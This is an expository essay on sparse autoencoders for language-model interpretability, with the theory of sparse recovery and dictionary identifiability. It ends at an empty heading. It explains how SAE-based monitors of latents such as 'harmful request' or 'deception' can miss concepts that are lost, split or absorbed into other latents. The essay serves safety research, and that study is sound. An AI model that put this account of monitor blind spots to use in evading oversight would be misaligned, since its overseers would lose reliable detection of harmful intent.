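# When sparse autoencoders distort the concepts they are meant to isolate

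## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it is supposed to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a large language model. It rewrites each signal as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name, such as French text, a request for help with a crime, or a refusal. They would then have a readable list of what the model represents, which they could use to watch for particular content and change the model's behaviour. But the list can be wrong and look just as readable if the directions don't match concepts in this way.

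### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often take activations from it. The individual coordinates of these activations have no special status, because one could transform the whole space and undo the transformation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word vectors and extends it to the residual stream.

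Meaning, then, has to sit in directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept $j$ has a direction $w_j$, and an activation $x$ is roughly a sum

$$x \approx \sum_j s_j w_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the amount of concept $j$ present, which is zero for most concepts on most tokens. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". A *concept* here is a true underlying factor that the network represents. The research literature calls such factors "features" and often gives the same name to the units an SAE learns, which makes it easy to assume a match that someone still has to demonstrate.

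A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a tiny network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. They thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from this to real networks, though geometry supports the idea, since the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

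*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses three colours in two dimensions to show how concepts interfere when they outnumber the dimensions. Red has direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so any two directions are 120° apart and have an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. Suppose only red is present, at strength 1. Projecting the vector onto the three directions gives 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the others. Those two stray values are *interference*, and setting negative numbers to zero removes them. If green is then added at strength 0.4, the projections become 0.8 for red and $-0.1$ for green, so setting negative numbers to zero removes green even though it is present. Knowing that at most two colours are present is enough to determine their strengths from the vector,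 but this takes more than a projection. If all three can be present, different colours can produce the same vector. A dark red of $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon of $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ both land on $(\tfrac13, 0)$, and no method can distinguish them from that vector alone. An SAE relies on the assumption that real activations are sparse enough to avoid such collisions.

Researchers dispute how much trained models rely on superposition. The evidence against heavy reliance comes from studies of neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately). *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative values are treated separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone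 and Dunlap, 2026) finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counts how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, that number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 as the models grow, so even if each neuron has one main job, there are many to interpret.

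These results concern MLP neurons. The residual stream has no neurons to analyze in place of SAE features, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP. The results therefore challenge the use of SAEs on MLP layers more than on the residual stream. Even without superposition, SAEs would still make some of their worst errors, which appear even when every concept has its own perpendicular direction.

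### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 to describe natural images by a few active elements at a time. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, trained SAEs on language models to undo the superposition that Elhage and colleagues had described. The basic design has hardly changed since. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a *code* $z$, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

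$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry $z_i$ of the code is a *latent*, and there are many more latents than dimensions in $x$. To compute a latent's pre-activation, the encoder takes the inner product of the activation with the latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$, in the simplest case a ReLU, then sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction $d_i$, and these columns together form the *dictionary*. A latent therefore has an encoder row that determines when it fires and a dictionary direction that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. These two vectors need not agree, so a latent can have exactly the right direction and still not fire on inputs where the concept is present.

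The nonlinearity makes it possible to estimate rare concepts much more accurately when they share a dimension. Suppose two concepts point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and each is present at random on a small share of tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best purely linear estimate of either concept's amount accounts for half of its variance, however rare the concepts are. A ReLU accounts for about 99% if each concept is present on one token in a hundred, and it errs only when both occur together.

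Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Designers fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty toward zero by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents to match. Training uses no human labels. People, or now other language models, name the latents afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one fires.

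There are three common ways to enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty in the formula above grows with the total size of the latents, so training pushes small values to zero but also shrinks large ones. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, keeps only values above it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

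Two numbers usually describe the result. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one activation. *Variance explained* is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

with $\bar x$ the mean activation; the fraction being subtracted is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For a sense of scale, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents on the residual stream of two small language models, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. Earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200. The largest SAEs run to tens of millions of latents, of which many may never fire.

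What the dictionary leaves out is the *error term*, $e = x - \hat{x}$. By definition, then,

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e,$$

which is exact for any SAE, good or bad. Every part of the activation ends up somewhere on the right-hand side. The trouble lies in where.

### From a code to an alarm or an edit

The standard tool for detecting a concept is a *linear probe*, which needs no SAE. It is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ and classifies the concept as present when the sum exceeds a threshold. A *k-sparse probe* is the same kind of classifier restricted to $k$ chosen latents. Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept. With $k = 1$, the probe is a single latent and a threshold, which is what people have in mind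 when they propose to monitor a latent labelled "deception". Because a linear probe uses the whole activation, including the error term, comparing the two probes on the same examples gives a rough idea of what is lost by using the code. Neither probe shows whether the model uses the information, because, as Shi and colleagues note, linear probes can detect many properties even in networks with random weights.

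*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction. With an SAE, the usual edit sets latent $i$ to some value $c$, decodes the altered code, and adds the error term back so that nothing else changes. Substituting into the identity above gives

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i .$$

The procedure amounts to shifting the activation along one dictionary direction, $d_i$. The encoder affects only the size of the shift, through $z_i$. The rest of the effect depends on what $d_i$ contains, regardless of the latent's label.

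Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in mild language, how to get into a neighbour's bank account, and the model's activation has a component along a direction for harmful intent. The SAE's encoder computes the code from this activation. A monitor then raises an alarm because the latent labelled "harmful request" exceeds its threshold, or a steering system increases a "refusal" latent and the model declines. The SAE can distort the concept in three ways between the activation and the alarm.

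The concept may be **lost** because no dictionary direction covers it, or because the encoder leaves the matching latent at zero and no other latent compensates. Its component then falls into the error term. No choice of latents will recover it from the code, and there is no latent to steer with, although a linear probe on $x$ may still find it. The model still computes with the original activation, so the concept can affect its behavior even though the monitor has no access to it.

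The concept may be **scattered** among several latents, with one firing on bank fraud, another on weapons, and a third on stalking. This is called feature splitting, and it is the mildest of the three distortions because a k-sparse probe with a larger $k$ can combine the latents. However, a monitor on one latent detects only part of the concept, and an edit to one latent may change only part of the behaviour.

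The concept may also be **attached to the wrong latent**, one whose label names something else. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE latent that fires on words beginning with S, but not on the word "short". A latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction also carries the "begins with S" information. The paper calls this feature absorption. In the bank example, a latent for account passwords might carry the harmful-intent component while the "harmful request" latent stays at zero. The reconstruction would still be accurate, but a monitor watching the "harmful request" latent would miss the request, and steering with the password latent would unintentionally change harmful intent too. The paper warns against relying on latents as classifiers for this reason, and names bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where it matters that a latent tracks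 the whole concept.

The three can occur together. Part of a concept may be in the error term and part in latents labelled as other concepts. A monitor that doesn't fire gives the same output in every case.

### Why training does not settle the matter

The loss is computed from the activation, the reconstruction and the code. It doesn't include the true amounts $s_j$ or the true directions $w_j$, because nobody knows them for a language model. Researchers optimise reconstruction and sparsity as stand-ins, but neither is evidence of recovery on its own. A dictionary made of the coordinate axes, with one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half, reconstructs every activation exactly without learning anything. A code of all zeros is perfectly sparse but holds no information about the activation.

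Requiring both accurate reconstruction and sparsity does constrain an SAE, but less than it seems to. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would be a lookup table with one latent for each activation, so it could not represent that two inputs share a concept.

Practical SAEs are far from that limit, but the same pressure applies to them. Take two concepts with perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each concept reconstructs the activation with two active latents and an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single latent for the combination, pointing along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs it equally well with one active latent and a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The dictionary that merges the concepts therefore has the lower loss on this input. Whether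 merging lowers the loss overall depends on how often the two concepts occur together and whether the dictionary has a spare latent, so the result depends on the statistics of the data as well as on what the model represents.

SAEs sometimes recover the intended concepts. When Chanin and colleagues generated artificial activations from four perpendicular concepts that fired independently, their SAE learned exactly one latent for each. After a single change, which made one concept fire only when another did, the SAE no longer recovered that pair.

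## When a sparse code can be recovered from a known dictionary

An SAE has to learn which directions a model uses and work out how much of each one a given activation contains. The amounts are hard to work out even when the directions are known, because there are more directions than dimensions. Mathematicians studied this problem in the 2000s as *compressed sensing*, which aims to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. David Donoho, Michael Elad, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao published much of the basic theory between 2003 and 2006.

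Let $y$ be an activation after subtracting the decoder bias. Put the $n$ known directions, each of length 1, side by side as the columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows. The task is to find the code $z$ in

$$y = Wz, \qquad m < n.$$

Recovering $z$ means solving $m$ equations for $n$ unknowns. If $Wu = 0$, then $z + u$ gives the same activation as $z$, so infinitely many codes fit. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and a common dictionary size for it is 16,384. That leaves at least 14,080 independent ways to change the code without changing the activation, and sparsity has to rule out all of them.

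### When only one sparse code fits

A code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. If two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation under the dictionary $W$, then $W(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. So if $W$ sends no non-zero $2k$-sparse vector to zero, each activation has at most one $k$-sparse code.

It is also necessary that $W$ sends no non-zero $2k$-sparse vector to zero. If it sends one to zero, that vector's non-zero entries can be split into two groups of at most $k$, and reversing the signs in one group gives two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candès and Tao, 2005) uses this argument to show why linear dependencies among a few columns prevent recovery, while those that involve many columns present no obvious obstacle.

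In 2003, Donoho and Elad gave the name *spark* to the smallest number of columns of $W$ that are linearly dependent. The uniqueness condition is $\text{spark}(W) > 2k$. Any $m+1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most $m+1$. Columns drawn at random reach that maximum with probability 1, according to the review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009). In a random dictionary with 2,304 dimensions, every code with up to 1,152 active latents is therefore unique, and SAEs normally use far fewer.

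Computing the spark of a particular dictionary means searching through subsets of its columns, which is infeasible for a dictionary this large. The spark also doesn't account for noise. Columns that are almost dependent count as independent, even though a tiny error in $y$ could then make a very different code fit best.

### Coherence, and what it guarantees at real sizes

A cruder quantity is easy to compute. The *mutual coherence* of a dictionary with columns of length 1 is the largest overlap between any two of them:

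$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle|.$$

To connect it to the spark, take a non-zero $u$ with $Wu = 0$ and form the inner product of $Wu$ with $w_i$. This gives $u_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} u_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$, and therefore

$$|u_i| \le \mu \sum_{j \neq i} |u_j|.$$

Let $u_i$ be the largest entry and let $u$ have $p$ non-zero entries. The right-hand side is then at most $\mu (p-1)|u_i|$, so $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is at least that large, and every code is unique if

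$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

How small can $\mu$ be? The Welch bound gives a floor for any $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest pairwise overlap is at least about 0.0193. Even a dictionary that reached this floor would guarantee recovery only up to $k = 26$ active latents, near the bottom of the most interpretable range of 20 to 200. With random directions, the largest of the 134 million pairwise overlaps is roughly 0.12, which lowers the guarantee to four. If even one pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee drops to one.

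One pair with a large overlap lowers the limit even for codes that don't use it, because the proof replaces every overlap with the largest one. Tropp's *Greed is Good* introduces a *cumulative* coherence that adds up the overlaps instead. Applied to the inequality above, it shows that $2k$ columns can be dependent only if one of them has overlaps with the other $2k-1$ that total at least 1. Suppose one pair has a cosine of 0.5 and every other overlap is 0.0193. The largest total is $0.5 + 0.0193(2k-2)$, which stays below 1 up to $k = 13$. Codes are therefore guaranteed to be unique up to $k = 13$, compared with 26 without the pair and 1 under the original bound.

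### Finding the code

A sparse code can be hard to find even when it is unique. There are about $10^{66}$ ways to choose 20 latents out of 16,384, and finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every dictionary.

*Basis pursuit* avoids the search by minimising the sum of absolute values instead of the number of non-zero entries:

$$\min_z \|z\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wz = y.$$

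This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. It recovers the true code $z$ because of the same inequality. Adding $\mu|u_i|$ to both sides gives $|u_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\|u\|_1$, so any $k$ entries of $u$ hold less than half of $\|u\|_1$ when $k < \frac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. Changing $z$ to another solution $z + u$ lowers the sum on the latents where $z$ is active by at most the part of $\|u\|_1$ that lies there. It raises the sum on all other latents by the rest of $\|u\|_1$, which is more than half. The overall sum therefore increases, so $z$ is the minimum.

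Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative with the same guarantee. It picks the direction that overlaps most with $y$, fits its amount, and subtracts the result. It then repeats these steps on what remains, refitting the amounts of all the chosen directions each time.

Real activations rarely fit exactly, so it is common to allow some error and minimise

$$\tfrac12\|y - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

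This is almost the SAE's training loss, except that $W$ is fixed and the method solves for $z$ separately on each activation. *Iterative thresholding* starts from $z = 0$ and repeats one update:

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\!\left(z + \eta\, W^\top (y - Wz)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves every entry towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) adds momentum by starting each update from a point slightly further along the previous move. Its excess loss over the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put the usual number of steps at 100 to 300 per activation.

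In the earlier three-colour example, with red at 1 and green at 0.4, green's projection was negative, so a single projection with a threshold at zero lost it. Iterative thresholding recovers it. With a step size of $\tfrac23$, a negligible $\lambda$ and negative values set to zero, the first step gives the code $(0.53, 0, 0)$. Subtracting that much red from the activation leaves a remainder whose overlap with green is positive, about 0.17, so the second step gives $(0.71, 0.11, 0)$. Each later step removes a third of the remaining error, and after ten steps both values are within about 0.01 of the truth. An SAE's encoder makes only one pass, so it cannot use the remainder to correct the code.

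### Why recovery usually works beyond the guarantee

Bruckstein and colleagues tested basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit on a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. The dictionary's coherence was 0.424, so the coherence-based guarantee covered only codes with one active entry. They generated 100 random codes at each level of sparsity, and both algorithms recovered the codes with up to 26 active entries. That is about half the theoretical limit, since the dictionary's spark of 101 makes codes with up to 50 active entries unique.

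The guarantee is so conservative because it has to hold for every code, including one whose active directions all overlap as much as possible and interfere with the same sign. Most codes produce much less interference. If 100 latents of strength 1 are active in a random dictionary with 2,304 dimensions, their overlaps with some other direction are typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ each. The overlaps have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the total interference is about 0.2. The coherence bound uses the maximum overlap, 0.12, for every latent, which gives $100 \times 0.12 = 12$.

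Candès and Tao's restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole groups of columns instead of pairs. A dictionary satisfies it at order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1 - \delta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Wz\|_2^2 \le (1 + \delta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every $s$-sparse $z$. At order $2k$, with $\delta_{2k} < 1$, the left-hand inequality is enough to make $k$-sparse codes unique, because two different codes must produce activations some distance apart. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use exactly this one-line argument, and they build the left-hand inequality into their definition of the linear representation hypothesis.

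Unlike the spark, the RIP also limits the damage from noise. If two $k$-sparse codes both reproduce $y$ to within a distance $\varepsilon$, their images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and so

$$\|z - z'\|_2 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta_{2k}}}.$$

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 raise the restricted isometry constant $\delta_2$ to at least 0.5. This overlap makes the code more sensitive to noise but doesn't make recovery impossible. Basis pursuit needs a smaller constant than uniqueness does.

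Checking the RIP on a given dictionary is as hopeless as computing the spark. With $k = 20$ there are about $10^{120}$ groups of 40 columns. What makes the property useful is a result about random matrices: with high probability, a matrix of random Gaussian entries satisfies it as soon as

$$m \ge C\,k \ln(n/k)$$

for some constant $C$. The number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to $k$. With coherence it has to grow like $k^2$, because $\mu$ can't fall much below $1/\sqrt m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$.

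Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how many dimensions recovery needs. They generated codes with 3 to 10 active entries out of 50 to 200, projected them through random matrices without noise, and ran FISTA with the true dictionary. As they added dimensions, the correlation between recovered and true amounts jumped to nearly 1 at about $C = 2$. The table shows the results of applying this and the other conditions to 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

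| Condition | Largest number of active latents |
|---|---|
| Spark of a random dictionary (uniqueness only) | 1,152 |
| Measured transition at $C = 2$, extrapolated | about 280 |
| Coherence at the Welch bound | 26 |
| Coherence of a random dictionary | 4 |
| Coherence with one pair at cosine 0.5 | 1 |

The figure of 280 is the most relevant to practice but the least certain, because the largest dictionary in the experiment had 200 columns. If the figure holds and an SAE's dictionary behaves like a random one, an L0 of 100 is well within the range where the SAE's codes could be recovered.

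### Reading a code with linear probes

FISTA is a non-linear method. Linear probes are much cheaper, and the next layer of a network also begins by taking weighted sums. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. *Linear representation* means that $y = Wz$. *Linear accessibility* means that each concept $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ with $\langle b_i, y \rangle \approx z_i$. Substituting one into the other gives

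$$\langle b_i, y \rangle = z_i \langle b_i, w_i \rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j \langle b_i, w_j \rangle.$$

The sum on the right is interference. A probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* concepts' directions, but it doesn't have to point along its own concept's direction. Garg and colleagues construct cases where the probe is almost perpendicular to that direction too.

Suppose every probe must be accurate to within $\tau$ on every $k$-sparse code with entries between −1 and 1. Up to $k$ overlaps can add together, so keeping each one below $\tau/k$ is enough. Random directions achieve that in about $k^2 \log n / \tau^2$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of directions and probes does much better: for fixed $\tau$, the number of dimensions must be at least of order

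$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}.$$

The proof uses the $n \times n$ table of values $\langle b_i, w_j \rangle$, which should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. Because the vectors $b_i$ and $w_j$ have $m$ dimensions, the table has rank at most $m$, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some large off-diagonal entries. Applying this to every large subset of concepts shows that, if $m$ is too small, some probe has an overlap above $\tau/k$ with at least $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so when only those $k$ concepts are active, the probe's error exceeds $\tau$. The bound hardly changes when each probe has a bias and an activation function. This matters for SAE encoders because they compute each latent this way.

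Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million concepts, 100 of them active. Non-linear recovery needs $100 \ln(10^4)$, or about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions, which by these estimates is enough for non-linear but not linear recovery. Both estimates assume that all the unknown constants equal one. With the measured $C = 2$, non-linear recovery would need about 1,840 dimensions, still fewer than 4,096. The linear estimate is less certain because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for $\tau > \sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, which here means a tolerance above 2.2. A probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't meaningfully constrain this example. At a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem applies only up to 36 active concepts out of a million.

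The linear bound is also a worst case, and probes do better on typical codes. With 100 random concepts active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference on any one probe has a standard deviation of about $10/64 = 0.16$. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 then gives a false alarm on about 0.07% of activations, which is low enough to detect a single concept well. But reading out all million concepts this way gives about 700 false alarms per activation, compared with 100 concepts that are actually present, which makes linear readout of the whole code useless.

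### The toy with three concepts in two dimensions

Papers on SAEs often illustrate recovery with three concepts ($n = 3$), at most two of them active ($k = 2$), in two dimensions ($m = 2$). O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this case to show what an encoder gets wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that sparse coding recovers all three concepts in their version, while an SAE doesn't. The example meets the rule of thumb $m \ge k\ln(n/k)$ with the constant set to one, since $2 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.8$. But it fails the spark condition, because uniqueness for $k = 2$ requires a spark above 4 and the spark can't exceed 3 in two dimensions.

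The colours give an example of this failure. Red at 1 and green at 0.4 give the activation $(0.8, 0.35)$, and so do red at 0.6 and blue at −0.4. Both codes have two active entries, but the absolute values sum to 1.4 in the first and 1.0 in the second, so basis pursuit selects the second even though the first is correct.

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs normally exclude negative amounts, which removes the false solution. Non-negative $k$-sparse codes are all unique exactly when every non-zero $u$ with $Wu = 0$ has more than $k$ positive entries or more than $k$ negative ones. To see why, suppose two different non-negative $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, and let $u = z - z'$. Then $Wu = 0$, and $u$ has at most $k$ entries of each sign, because its positive entries can occur only where $z$ is active and its negative entries only where $z'$ is active. Conversely, if a non-zero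 $u$ with $Wu = 0$ has at most $k$ entries of each sign, its positive part and the absolute value of its negative part are two different non-negative $k$-sparse codes for the same activation.

In the toy there is only one such $u$, up to scale, and it has three entries. For $k = 2$, codes are unique only if all three entries have the same sign. Some positive combination of the three directions then adds up to zero, so the directions surround the origin. The colours meet this condition because red, green and blue cancel in equal amounts. But if the three directions lie within a half-plane, the middle one is a positive combination of the outer two, and no method can distinguish it from that mixture. Reversing a direction flips the sign of its entry in $u$. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so all eight sign patterns are equally likely. Only two of them give unique codes, so a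 random version of the toy has unique codes one time in four.

Recovery in the toy model therefore depends on the signs of the coefficients and a lucky arrangement of the dictionary vectors. The theory that papers usually cite alongside the model doesn't explain it. The toy model also represents language models poorly because it has as many active concepts as dimensions, whereas an SAE on Gemma 2 2B might have 100 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. At that ratio, a dictionary with well-spread vectors has unique codes regardless of their coefficients' signs.

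### What a language model may do differently

Recovery in these results depends on sparse codes, well-spread directions and small noise, and a language model may not provide any of them.

Exact sparsity is the least plausible assumption. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, considered it unrealistic for most practical data and assumed a sparse signal plus a small remainder. In a model, that remainder would include every concept that is only faintly present. A thousand concepts at a strength of 0.02, in nearly perpendicular directions, add up to a vector of length about 0.6, which is not small compared with a concept of strength 1.

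A model's directions also need not be spread out like random ones, since related concepts may well have similar directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained SAEs often learn a direction together with its near-opposite, which pushes the coherence almost to 1. With non-negative codes, an exactly opposite pair is harmless as long as only one of the two is active at a time. If both are active, the activation contains only the difference between their coefficients, so adding the same amount to both leaves the activation unchanged.

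A condition on every possible code can thus fail because of combinations that never occur, so Nelson and colleagues check the RIP only on groups of latents from pairs of codes seen in the data. They also let latents take negative values, so one direction can serve both signs, and they report that the resulting dictionaries approximately satisfy the relaxed condition. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a reason the underlying model might already have suitable directions. Suppose the correct labels depend on sparse concepts only through a projection with spark above $2k$. A classifier that has enough dimensions and reaches the minimum of its training loss then inherits that spark in the part of its activations that affects the output. No one has shown that a language model's training meets those conditions.

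Noise may be the most serious difficulty, because SAEs leave so much of the activation unexplained. Bruckstein and colleagues give the following bound for the sparsest code $\hat z$ that fits $y$ to within $\varepsilon$, when the true code $z$ does so too:

$$\|\hat z - z\|_2^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{1 - \mu(2k - 1)}.$$

If the Gemma-sized dictionary's coherence equals the Welch bound, the error in the code can be up to 4 times as long as the noise with 20 active latents and up to 16 times with 26. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance has an error term about 45% as long as the centred activation, so with 20 active latents the error in the code can be up to 1.8 times as long as that activation. This is typically longer than the whole code, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

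As with the noiseless guarantee, Donoho and colleagues found that typical behaviour in synthetic tests was far better than their bounds. The bounds still show that weak concepts are most at risk. Orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to choose the right latents only if the weakest active one stands out from the noise. For the same dictionary with ten active latents, that latent's value must be more than three times the length of the noise vector. If the noise is 45% as long as the activation, even the weakest active concept would have to be longer than the activation itself. A faint trace of harmful intent in an otherwise ordinary request would fall far below that threshold.

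## When the dictionary itself must be learned

Compressed sensing takes the dictionary as given and looks for the code. An SAE starts with activations alone and has to find both. If the columns of $Y$ are activations and the columns of $Z$ are their codes, training looks for both factors of

$$Y = WZ.$$

Without sparsity, any invertible $n \times n$ matrix $M$ turns one solution into another, because $WZ = (WM^{-1})(MZ)$. Mixing the entries of sparse codes usually makes them dense, so limiting the number of active entries excludes most choices of $M$. The limit still allows reordering the concepts, or changing the length of a direction and adjusting its amounts to compensate. A dictionary is *identifiable* if these are the only changes the data allow.

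The spark and the RIP are properties of a fixed dictionary, and they determine whether an activation has only one sparse code in that dictionary. Identifiability, meaning whether the activations are consistent with only one dictionary, also depends on which concepts occur together in the data.

### Concepts need changing company

Suppose two concepts are active at a time. Every activation that combines concepts 1 and 2 lies in the plane spanned by their directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Enough of these activations determine the plane but not the two directions, because many other pairs of directions in the plane can reproduce the same activations with two active latents. Activations that combine concepts 1 and 3 lie in another plane, which meets the first in a line along $w_1$. The data therefore have to include each concept in combination with different concepts.

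*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proved a general version for $k$ active concepts. The proof requires every possible group of $k$ concepts to occur in at least $k+1$ activations, in amounts varied enough to span all $k$ dimensions. Activations from different groups must not line up by accident, and the true dictionary and any rival must both have a spark above $2k$.

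In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) removed the conditions on the rival dictionary. If the true dictionary has a spark above $2k$, then $k+1$ activations from each group of $k$ concepts, mixed in random amounts, are enough to identify the concepts with probability 1. Activations from one group span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and a rival dictionary that reproduces them with $k$-sparse codes must span the same subspace with $k$ of its own directions. Once the subspaces are matched for every group, their intersections give the individual directions. Any training method that reproduces such data exactly with $k$-sparse codes has therefore found the true concepts.

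Researchers can't apply this guarantee to language models, partly because it requires too much data. With 16,384 concepts and 20 active at a time, $k+1$ activations from every group come to about $10^{67}$, while a long SAE training run uses about $10^{10}$. That many activations are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer are enough under stronger assumptions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved that on the order of $n \log n$ activations determine the codes when there are exactly as many concepts as dimensions and the codes are random. It also gave an efficient algorithm for sufficiently sparse codes. For 2,304 concepts, $n \ln n$ is only about 18,000. But having only as many concepts as dimensions rules out superposition, and concepts in real text don't combine at random.

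### When the directions are slightly wrong

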